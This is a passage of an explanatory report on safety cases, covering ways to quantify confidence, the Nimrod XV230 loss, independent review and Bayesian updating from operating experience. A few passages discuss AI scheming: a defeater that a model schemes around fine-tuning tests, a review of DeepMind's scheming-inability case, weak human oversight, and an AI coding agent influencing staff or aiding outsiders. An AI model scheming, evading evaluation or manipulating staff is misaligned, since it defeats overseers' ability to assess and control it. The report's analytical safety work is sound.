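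Wrongly assuming independence can make the calculated confidence too low or too high, depending on whether the argument needs both claims or either one is enough. The table shows two claims with 90% confidence in each.

| How the doubts are related | Both claims must be true | Either claim is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81% | 99% |
| Both false together or not at all | 90% | 90% |
| Never false together | 80% | 100% |

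When an argument needs every part to hold, multiplying the parts' probabilities slightly understates confidence if the parts share causes of failure. But if one part backs up another, as with the two shutdown channels, a shared cause can remove nearly all the benefit of the backup. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous in arguments that rely on backups, which seem the most reassuring.

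With both the product and the sum, every added claim that is less than certain lowers the result, so a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that deleting a whole branch of the argument raises the score, although the argument should then fail the logical check because of the gap.

### A panel of language models

Any such calculation needs starting figures for the evidence. Experts often disagree about these, and outsiders cannot reproduce their judgements. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with a language model. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

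The panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now much weaker than newer ones. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. A session ended after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to panellists whose answers had changed least.

As a check, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. Its estimates were also less extreme, which limits what calibration shows. A forecaster who always gives the long-run average is well calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one case from another.

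They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters to the cyberattack case were to be valid. The panel put seven between 62% and 73%, including the concern that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. It put the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around the fine-tuning used to test it, at 19%. Ten repeat runs gave nearly the same figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

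That makes the method reproducible, which was one of its aims, but doesn't ensure that its answers are right. Fifty copies of one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The check also used general forecasting questions, and nobody has scored the panel on safety claims that later turned out true or false. Barrett and colleagues think a mix of people and models would do better.

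### Asking why there are several subclaims

In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and the sum for general use. Their December 2025 report replaces these with a method whose first step is to ask why a claim has several subclaims. They represent doubt about a claim as a set of scenarios in which the claim is false. Each subclaim rules out some of these scenarios, and confidence in the claim depends on how much of the set the subclaims together rule out.

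If two subclaims support the same parent in different ways, the assessors multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. Suppose testing makes them 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code makes them 90% sure. The remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, so their confidence is 99.5%. If the subclaims deal with separate hazards, the assessors average the confidences, weighted by each hazard's share of the concern. If each step builds on the one before, they multiply their confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

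Bloomfield and Rushby apply the rules to one set of three subclaims, with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, relation unknown | Subtract the doubts from 1 | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional confidences (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76% |
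| Separate, equal shares of the concern | Average | 85% |
| Separate shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| Same concerns, complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| Same concerns, independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Different rules, applied to essentially the same starting figures, give doubts about the parent claim ranging from 0.3% to 45%. The choice of rule can therefore matter far more than the care taken over the estimates. Where the relations are more complex, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which judgements depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each judgement.

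With the new method, Bloomfield and Rushby get the same 22% for the cyberattack case. Detection, updating and shutdown form a chain, so the correct rule is to multiply the confidence in each step. They note that the product is exact here because each subclaim already assumes that the step before it succeeded.

Two of the rules need care when the hazard is catastrophic. Suppose three separate hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the concern, and confidence that each is under control is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average is 90.5%, which measures the share of the concern that the safety case has dealt with. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all three hazards are under control is only 68%, and a regulator may want that figure instead.

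The other problem concerns the side claim, which in the testing example is that the two kinds of evidence are independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence by confidence in the side claim. If confidence in the side claim is 90%, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%, below the 95% that testing gave alone. Yet the tests would still be evidence even if the two kinds turned out not to be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby's own rule for complete overlap gives 95%, which is a more sensible minimum.

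### Counting the doubts instead

Some engineers reject probabilities and instead measure confidence by counting the doubts they have resolved. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that a theory earns belief as people rule out the reasons it might be false. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, applied it to safety arguments. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, called Baconian probability, if a case has ten identified defeaters (reasons for doubt) and seven are resolved, it scores seven out of ten. This does not mean it has a 70% chance of being right. The concept is hard to define, and Graydon (2016) wrote a NASA report, *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, to define it.

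Counting how many of the identified defeaters have been resolved avoids invented probabilities and lets a reviewer see which doubts remain. But it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. It also penalises further searching, since finding an eleventh, unresolved defeater lowers the score from seven out of ten to seven out of eleven although the system has not changed.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The answer seems to depend on how well reviewers searched for defeaters. Suppose assessors are 90% sure of a case, and reviewers then search it and find no defeater that holds up. If the reviewers would have found a real flaw 70% of the time, confidence rises to about 97%. If they would have found it only 10% of the time, confidence rises to about 91%.

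Catalogues of defeaters are an attempt to help people find flaws in an argument. Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist for AI cyber cases that covers fallacies, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. One item is to check whether a key term such as "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 things to record about each defeater, including who found it, what it assumes, where it applies and what should prompt a review. In their example, wind shear higher up could defeat a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. They have published an open collection of cards, so a team building a new drone can start from doubts others have raised. They have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested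 whether users find more flaws with them.

### The NASA test

The most damaging criticism of numerical confidence came from NASA's Langley Research Center. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017). They changed the inputs to examples that the methods' inventors had used and found that all 12 methods could produce implausible results.

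In one example, a safety claim rested partly on the completeness of a hazard list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. A method whose result changes so little when the hazard list becomes worthless does not measure confidence in safety. In other examples, one weak subclaim had little effect on the result because many others were strong.

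Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures. They would reject a case with a worthless hazard list at the logical check, before calculating anything, and their rule would give it 0.009% in any case. This reply is convincing for that example but weaker for another, in which one subclaim has 95% confidence and the other 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because each smaller part would deserve less confidence. A better answer is that the ten parts should share the original subclaim's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%, although the result then depends on the weights, which are also a matter of judgement.

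Graydon and Holloway also complained that they knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice, because inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a historical study. The complaint still applies to the 2025 report, which answers the counterexamples but uses made-up numbers in its own examples and presents no test against systems whose later record is known.

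Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Diemert, Shortt and Weber asked 19 of them how they gain confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 had a negative view of these methods, five had no view or an unclear one, and one was positive. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the inputs. Others doubted that anyone could reduce a nuanced assessment to a number. At most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way they gain confidence.

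### Which uses survive

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the case for and against numbers with two American disasters. A number helps people find where they disagree, but it does harm when it replaces a specific worry. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number would have exposed the disagreement. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of the uncertainty.

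The safest use of these estimates is to compare parts of the same argument. In the cyberattack case, the developer could use them to see where extra work would help most. Raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would raise the total from 22% to 41%. Raising confidence in shutdown from 56% to 90% would raise it to 35%, and making the updating step certain would raise it only to 27%. Improving detection helps most, and still would if all the estimates were too high by a similar proportion. But the gains from detection and shutdown are close enough that different experts might reverse their order. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters in a similar way, starting with those that are likely to be valid, would weaken the argument most and take little effort to investigate.

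Numerical estimates of confidence can also help engineers compare designs, or decide how much evidence a less critical system can do without. Aviation software standards already relax their requirements for less critical software, and a confidence figure would show roughly how much each relaxation lowers confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that this helps less with the most critical systems, whose failure could be catastrophic, because it may be clear anyway that developers should make the greatest possible effort.

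None of these uses needs an accurate overall figure. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the absolute values "carry little significance", and *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the software that supports their method, rules out using them for overall decisions. Yet their 2025 report also proposes estimating the total risk by putting confidence in the argument into the kind of formula that Ord and colleagues used, which requires an absolute value. With a catastrophic hazard, the difference between 99% and 99.99% confidence could change the estimated risk a hundredfold, and no method of combining judgements has been shown to distinguish the two.

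When a decision depends on a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby advise stating the probability in the claim itself, as assessors of some nuclear systems do. The case must then directly support a figure such as 1 failure in 1,000 demands, using statistical tests and an explicit theory of reliability, and reviewers can challenge each step.

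## Independent challenge and the decision to accept the case

The people who know a system best usually write its safety case, and they usually want the system to run. Industries with catastrophic hazards therefore separate four roles. The author argues that the system is safe. An independent assessor, who gains nothing from a favourable answer, looks for mistakes in that argument. The regulator decides whether the law allows the system to operate. The risk owner, a named person with the authority to refuse, accepts the residual risk and is accountable for that decision.

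The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* makes the operators of British military aircraft responsible for the safety case. In civil aviation, the manufacturer argues that the design is safe, the maintenance organisation covers upkeep and the airline covers operation. The Authority thinks this division works because civil flying takes place in a stable, well-understood setting.

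A signature on a safety case may mean very little. Under one Ministry of Defence procedure, a person who "agreed" a safety case report confirmed that it fairly represented the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so somebody who knew almost nothing about the system could sign in good faith.

### Why authors overlook their own mistakes

An author who sets out to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, and tends to accept good test results while looking for ways to explain bad ones. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, called the result the "apologetic safety case", in which something doesn't work as intended but the author finds a reason why that is acceptable. The problem is worse when the case is written after the design is final, because an honest case might then force a redesign that nobody can afford.

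Auditors don't necessarily correct this. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, recalled a former railway inspector's evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

### The Nimrod safety case

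On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. If so, the danger came from the aircraft's design rather than a broken part. The manufacturers had added the duct in about 1969, extended it in about 1979 and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

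The ministry made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case, written between 2001 and 2005, was the best chance to catch the flaw. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team wrote the third and accepted the risks, so it was partly judging its own work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

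The authors got basic facts about the aircraft wrong, as the Military Aviation Authority sets out.

| What the authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it throughout flight to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
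| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

If the figure in the last row was a rate per aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 Nimrods in the air day and night. Any mechanic on the fleet could have seen that the figure was wrong. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the case, and few people there knew it existed.

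According to the inquiry's executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not shown they were under control, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "tolerable". In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

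Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of the period and flew more intensively from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but RAF staff already had the relevant facts, since earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape during refuelling and run back into the fuselage.

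### From safety cases to risk cases

Haddon-Cave kept the safety case but wanted to change who wrote it and what it claimed. He proposed renaming it the "risk case" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted the case to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Maintainers and operators would play a major part in writing it, and outside companies would not write it. A single register would list each aircraft's risks. He also called for an independent airworthiness authority. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had argued similarly that a case should claim "the risks are controlled", not "the system is safe", and should identify where work is still needed.

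Haddon-Cave's recommendation that the regulator own each risk case conflicts with the separation of roles, because a regulator that owns a case is badly placed to reject it. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up after the review, now leaves ownership of the case with the people accountable for the risk to life.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them, so the new name did not last either. The old problems also remained. The Military Aviation Authority found that many safety cases were still stores of evidence with no argument connecting it, and that people had a poor understanding of what the cases were for.

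Nimrod is an example of how such a process can fail, but we can't tell from one disaster how often that happens. Wilkinson, who reviewed a paper by Nancy Leveson for the US Chemical Safety Board, cited North Sea data in favour of safety cases and thought she gave Nimrod too much space in her criticism of them.

### What outside reviewers can find

QinetiQ was formally independent, but independence achieves little unless the assessors also have the time, information and willingness to look. Outsiders can examine a safety case with modest resources. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people, each working about a day a week for three months. They examined Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its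 own goals.

Many of the reviewers' findings concerned the claim itself. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release the model.

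The reviewers also searched for defeaters. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. One premise was that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers challenged it with two examples. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. A bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The first example is much better than the second, which falls short of the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change, but not how well those controls would stop a saboteur.

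The review took about four person-months and involved one round of comments and little contact with the developer. The reviewers say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information. To avoid group-think, they recommend that each reviewer form a view alone before the group discussion and before seeing the developer's own analysis. The review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps, but not how many they missed, because the total is unknown.

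Comparing a case with practice in another field can also expose gaps. In a later exercise on a fictional robot maker, engineers compared their safety case for an AI coding agent with British guidance on insider threats, meaning harm by an organisation's own staff. They found they had not considered an AI that influences employees or one that helps a hostile outsider gain access.

### Writing the case against

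A reviewer can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough. Leveson has suggested that reviewers set out to show that the system is unsafe, to offset the authors' bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes three counter-cases. One is that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Another is that human overseers are a weak safeguard, since AI systems work faster than people can check and overseers tire or defer to the machine. The third is that developers must also show that their organisation and processes are sound, as aviation and nuclear companies do.

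In a counter-case, critics organize scattered doubts into an argument that the developer has to answer, and they must support their own claims with evidence. The reviewers found the exercise useful, but no controlled study has compared it with ordinary review.

Some AI researchers, including Joshua Clymer and colleagues, use "risk case" to mean an opposing case that is reviewed alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about Haddon-Cave's term, but that is no reason to avoid asking someone to write the opposing case.

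Insiders who disagree also need a way to object. A dissent, a recorded objection from someone who knows the system, is useful only if the risk owner sees it in its original form. Organisations can go further and let named people veto a decision. OpenAI has rules on both dissent and vetoes.

### Stricter checks for more critical parts

No organisation can examine every part of a system with equal care. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Graduated assurance matches the effort spent on each part to the severity of its failure. The aviation software standard DO-178C does this by varying the number of objectives and how many of them someone other than the developer must verify.

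| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that need independent verification rises sixfold. Much of the extra assurance for the most critical software therefore comes from independent checking. Airliner software has a good safety record, but the standard is only one possible reason for it.

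The method depends on classifying each hazard correctly. By calling H73 "tolerable", the project team removed the reason to examine it more closely. Carmakers classify hazards by severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether someone could still avert the harm). Using that scheme, the reviewers of the Google DeepMind case judged that it needed a high level of rigour. The developer had published no such analysis.

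### Does writing a safety case distort judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases are bad for the people who write them, because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start to think like advocates. He would prefer them to collect evidence about risk. Feakins and colleagues reply that he is describing safety cases done badly, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They say that engineers in established industries gather evidence about hazards from the beginning of development, and the case brings that evidence together. They agree that the criticism fits much AI work, in which developers finish a model, find nothing wrong with it and then write the argument.

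The reply addresses when and how developers collect evidence, but not how the advocate thinks. An engineer can record hazards from the first day and still interpret each one in the system's favour. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same evidence, asking one to argue for safety and the other only to estimate the risk, and then comparing both groups' risk estimates. So far the dispute rests mainly on experience and analogy. Meanwhile, Greenblatt's objection is a good reason to assign the counter-case to people other than the advocates.

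### Testing the person who decides

A sound, well-reviewed case doesn't help if the risk owner doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that decision-makers state what they understand and that others test that understanding. They argue that the problem is growing because decisions are made faster and AI tools can now write a fluent safety case that nobody has thought through.

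Their method uses two documents. The Understanding Basis extends the safety case to show why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It identifies, for example, simplifications that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful. The Personal Understanding Statement comes from the decision-maker and covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to consider. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it.

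Nobody can master every detail, so the decision-maker marks which parts they understand directly, which they take on trust, and why. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must resolve the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. A signatory who had not read the Nimrod reports would have failed the proposed tests, which include explaining the system without notes, predicting what would happen if a safeguard were weaker, and finding two or three errors that an expert has planted in an analysis.

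The first of two trials concerned RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, whose machines share workspaces with people. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played its experts and decision-makers, who were considering whether to let an AI coding agent write robot software. The team started from Google DeepMind's published safety case, but that case relied on Google's own oversight and addressed harms far greater than RobotCorp's $10 million limit. They could not make a case for deployment, so they added controls and changed the question to whether RobotCorp should keep investing in controls and evidence.

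Writing the statements made team members admit gaps in a case they had helped to build. One knew what the oversight controls were for but not how well they worked, which the decision depended on. However, the team never ran the tests of understanding, had no evidence yet that the controls worked, and made no estimate of confidence. Each member also covered only one of the four subjects that a real decision-maker would need to cover.

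The second trial was a sketch that applied the method to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Barrett and colleagues found that the framework could accommodate the argument, with more weight on theory and indirect evidence. Neither trial showed that the process leads to better decisions. It is also unclear how far a chief executive may rely on a technical director who relies on a head of research who relies on the safety engineers.

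### How much confidence is enough

Suppose that running a system brings a benefit worth B and that a disaster would cost L. The assessors have doubt x about the safety claim, and if the claim is false, the chance of disaster is q. Leaving aside the small risk that remains if the claim is true, the benefit exceeds the expected loss only if x × q × L is less than B, or

x < B / (q × L)

The doubt that a decision-maker can tolerate therefore shrinks in proportion to the loss. The table uses an invented benefit of £10 million.

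| Cost of the disaster | Confidence needed if q is 1 in 10 | Confidence needed if q is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 90% | No minimum |
| £100 billion | 99.9% | 90% |
| £10 trillion | 99.999% | 99.9% |

In the top right-hand cell, the expected loss would be less than the benefit even if the claim were known to be false. The calculation is lenient because it assumes that enough successes could make up for a disaster. That assumption makes no sense for extinction or for people who never agreed to the risk.

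It also shows why a company should not set its own threshold. A company worth £2 billion cannot lose more than that. If q is 1 in 10, going ahead at 95% confidence would be in its own interest, even if the disaster would cost everyone else £100 billion and the threshold should therefore be 99.9%.

This is also a reason to put the burden of proof on the operator, who has the information and gains from going ahead. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system should not start. The burden can easily be reversed unnoticed, especially when the system is already running. The Nimrod was already flying, so people treated its safety as established and the safety case as paperwork. Engineers testified that, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, managers had expected them to prove that launching was unsafe.

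### When the required confidence is out of reach

Methods of measuring confidence are too crude to tell 99.9% from 99.999%, so more analysis of the same argument is unlikely to establish the higher figure. Reducing q or L is more promising. In the table, an independent safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 does as much as a hundredfold reduction in doubt, provided it really is independent. Limiting the system to fewer sites or less dangerous tasks reduces the loss directly.

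The RobotCorp team instead made a smaller decision to invest in controls, which needs less confidence than deployment because it is reversible. But each investment makes it harder to refuse deployment later, so the risk owner should set the standard for deployment before the money is spent.

If the known doubts are still serious at this point, the risk owner has to reject the case, at least for the proposed use. If the Nimrod project team had taken hazard H73 seriously in 2005, it could have kept the fleet flying and either stopped in-flight refuelling or shut off the hot air supply after engine start until engineers found a permanent fix. But the replacement aircraft was years late, and if it had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have left service before the fire. Risk owners find it easier to refuse a safety case if they have arranged an alternative before it reaches them.

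## Revising the case as operating experience comes in

When a risk owner accepts a safety case, much of the argument is still a forecast. Operation then produces evidence that no test could. Engineers call a safety case dynamic when they keep revising its argument as this evidence arrives, which they can do only if someone recorded the original case's assumptions.

### Assumptions and indicators

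The shutdown argument assumed one demand a year, and the risk grows in proportion if demands become more frequent. An operator who counts demands will soon notice such a change, but one who watches only for failed shutdowns may not notice until there is an accident.

A count of demands is a simple safety indicator. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) build an indicator from a metric, a threshold and an exposure, for example no more than two failures in ten operations. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, attaches each indicator to a claim in the safety case, so engineers know which step of the argument to re-examine after a breach. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) separate lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones, such as sensor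 errors. For a catastrophic hazard, operators have to rely on leading indicators because the first accident may be the catastrophe itself.

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, using a neural network to find the centre line. One safeguard switches the network off when the network can't detect the markings properly. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%. Suppose that operators later leave the network on for longer, to clear the runway sooner, and that by the original standard the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 operations. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is still in the same risk category. If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the approved level,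 possibly before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift.

Their indicator allows two failures in ten operations, which would make it a poor alarm. A safeguard that still worked 75% of the time, as it did in testing, would fail three or more times in 47% of sets of ten operations. Counting over more operations with the same 20% allowance would cause more false alarms, because the allowance is below the 25% failure rate found in testing. With 20 failures allowed in 100 operations, the alarm would sound about 85% of the time. Reducing false alarms would require an allowance above 25%, which would make the indicator slower to reveal a real problem.

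Averages have the opposite weakness, because a long good record hides a recent bad one. In Herd and Heinemann's example, software that detects traffic cones around roadworks found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%) in testing. If it then missed ten cones in a row on the road, the combined figure would fall only to 95.3%. They therefore propose a rule that cuts confidence immediately when an indicator crosses its threshold, and they accept that the result is no longer a standard Bayesian probability. The result is useful as an alarm but unsuitable for risk calculations.

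Indicators also cover only what somebody thought to measure. Operators therefore review the case after any accident, near miss, design change or relevant discovery elsewhere, and at fixed intervals, as in the periodic reviews of Sizewell B. Indicators and reviews help only if somebody has the authority to stop the system. It is best to agree beforehand which findings will stop it, and to give the decision to someone who would not lose money or standing by making it.

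### What to revise

An operator who finds a problem can revise the safety case, the system or the permitted use. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless truck that cannot drive safely in heavy snow, so it has to recognise the snow and stop safely. One indicator is how often it fails to recognise heavy snow.

| What the operator revises | Example | Effect on the risk |
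|---|---|---|
| The document | Correct the threshold, or add a missing step to the argument | None by itself |
| The system | Fit better sensors | Lower if the change works, but it may introduce new faults |
| The permitted use | Keep the trucks off the road when snow is likely | Lower at once |

Loba and colleagues expect many early breaches to require only a correction to the threshold or the assumptions behind it. A correction is reasonable when the original figure was a guess, but a team under pressure can also loosen a threshold until the results fit, which is a form of practical drift. An independent assessor should approve any loosening, and the old threshold should stay on the record.

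When the hazard is serious, it makes sense to restrict use first, because the operator can do this before anyone understands the cause, whereas a repair requires a correct diagnosis.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Operating experience can also justify more confidence. The difficulty is working out how much, because an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out, when there have been few or no failures the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem in four steps:

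1. The assessors state only what they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure.
2. They consider every prior that fits this statement.
3. They update each prior on the operating record.
4. They adopt the least favourable result.

There are infinitely many priors to consider, but in problems like the one below, the worst prior puts all its weight on two failure rates, one good and one bad, so the assessors only have to find the bad rate that gives the worst result.

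Take the earlier illustration of a new airliner. The assessors are 90% sure that the system fails on 1 mission in 10 million, and they think that otherwise it fails on 1 in 100. Before any operation, the risk on the next mission is about 1 in 1,000. The system then completes 1,000 missions without a failure. Each possibility keeps its original weight multiplied by its chance of producing that record:

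- good system: 0.9 × 0.9999999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9
- bad system: 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000043

The chance that the system is bad has fallen from 10% to about 4.8 in a million. The risk on the next mission is now

0.0000001 + 0.0000048 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00000015

or about 1.5 in 10 million. A system that failed on 1 mission in 100 would almost certainly have failed by now.

But this result depends on knowing how often a bad system would fail. If the assessors don't know, they have to find the failure rate that leaves the most risk. A system that failed on half its missions would have been found out, while one that failed on 1 in a million would probably have passed but adds little risk. The worst rate is about 1 in 1,000, because such a system has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 missions without a failure and is still dangerous. Its contribution is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.37, or 0.000037, and dividing by the total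 weight of 0.937 gives about 4 in 100,000, some 400 times the claimed rate.

| Missions without a failure | Risk if a bad system is known to fail on 1 mission in 100 | Worst case if its rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 6.8 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |

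In the last column, ten times as many missions reduce the risk roughly tenfold. Bringing the worst case down to twice the claimed rate would take about 400,000 missions without a failure.

A backup claim would close the gap faster, but it must be stronger than the one needed before operation began. After 1,000 successful missions, showing that the system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 missions would add little, because the record already supports almost as much. If the assessors could be certain that the failure rate was at most 1 in 100,000, the risk would fall to about 1 in a million.

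The same method can shorten the testing of driverless cars. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) consider assessors who are 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers and want 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. The assessors need 69 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The worst-case prior puts the remaining 10% on a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because that is the hardest to detect. The reduction in miles depends entirely on the assessors' initial 90% confidence, which the developer has to justify by other means.

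### Using limited operation to earn wider operation

Bishop and colleagues argue that a regulator deciding about next year needs to know only the chance that the system will get through that year without an accident, not the failure rate over the system's whole life. If that chance is high enough, the system can operate for another year, and a year without accidents then justifies longer or larger-scale operation. They call this process "confidence bootstrapping".

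The simplest version starts with the assessors' confidence that the system has no dangerous design fault. If this is 90%, the chance of an accident over any length of future operation is at most 10%. Past operation without accidents lowers this figure further. The table shows how confident the assessors must be at the start to reach a given confidence that the next period will be free of accidents, after a past period without any.

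| Length of the next period compared with the past | Initial confidence needed for 90% | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Three times as long | 80% | 90% | 98% |
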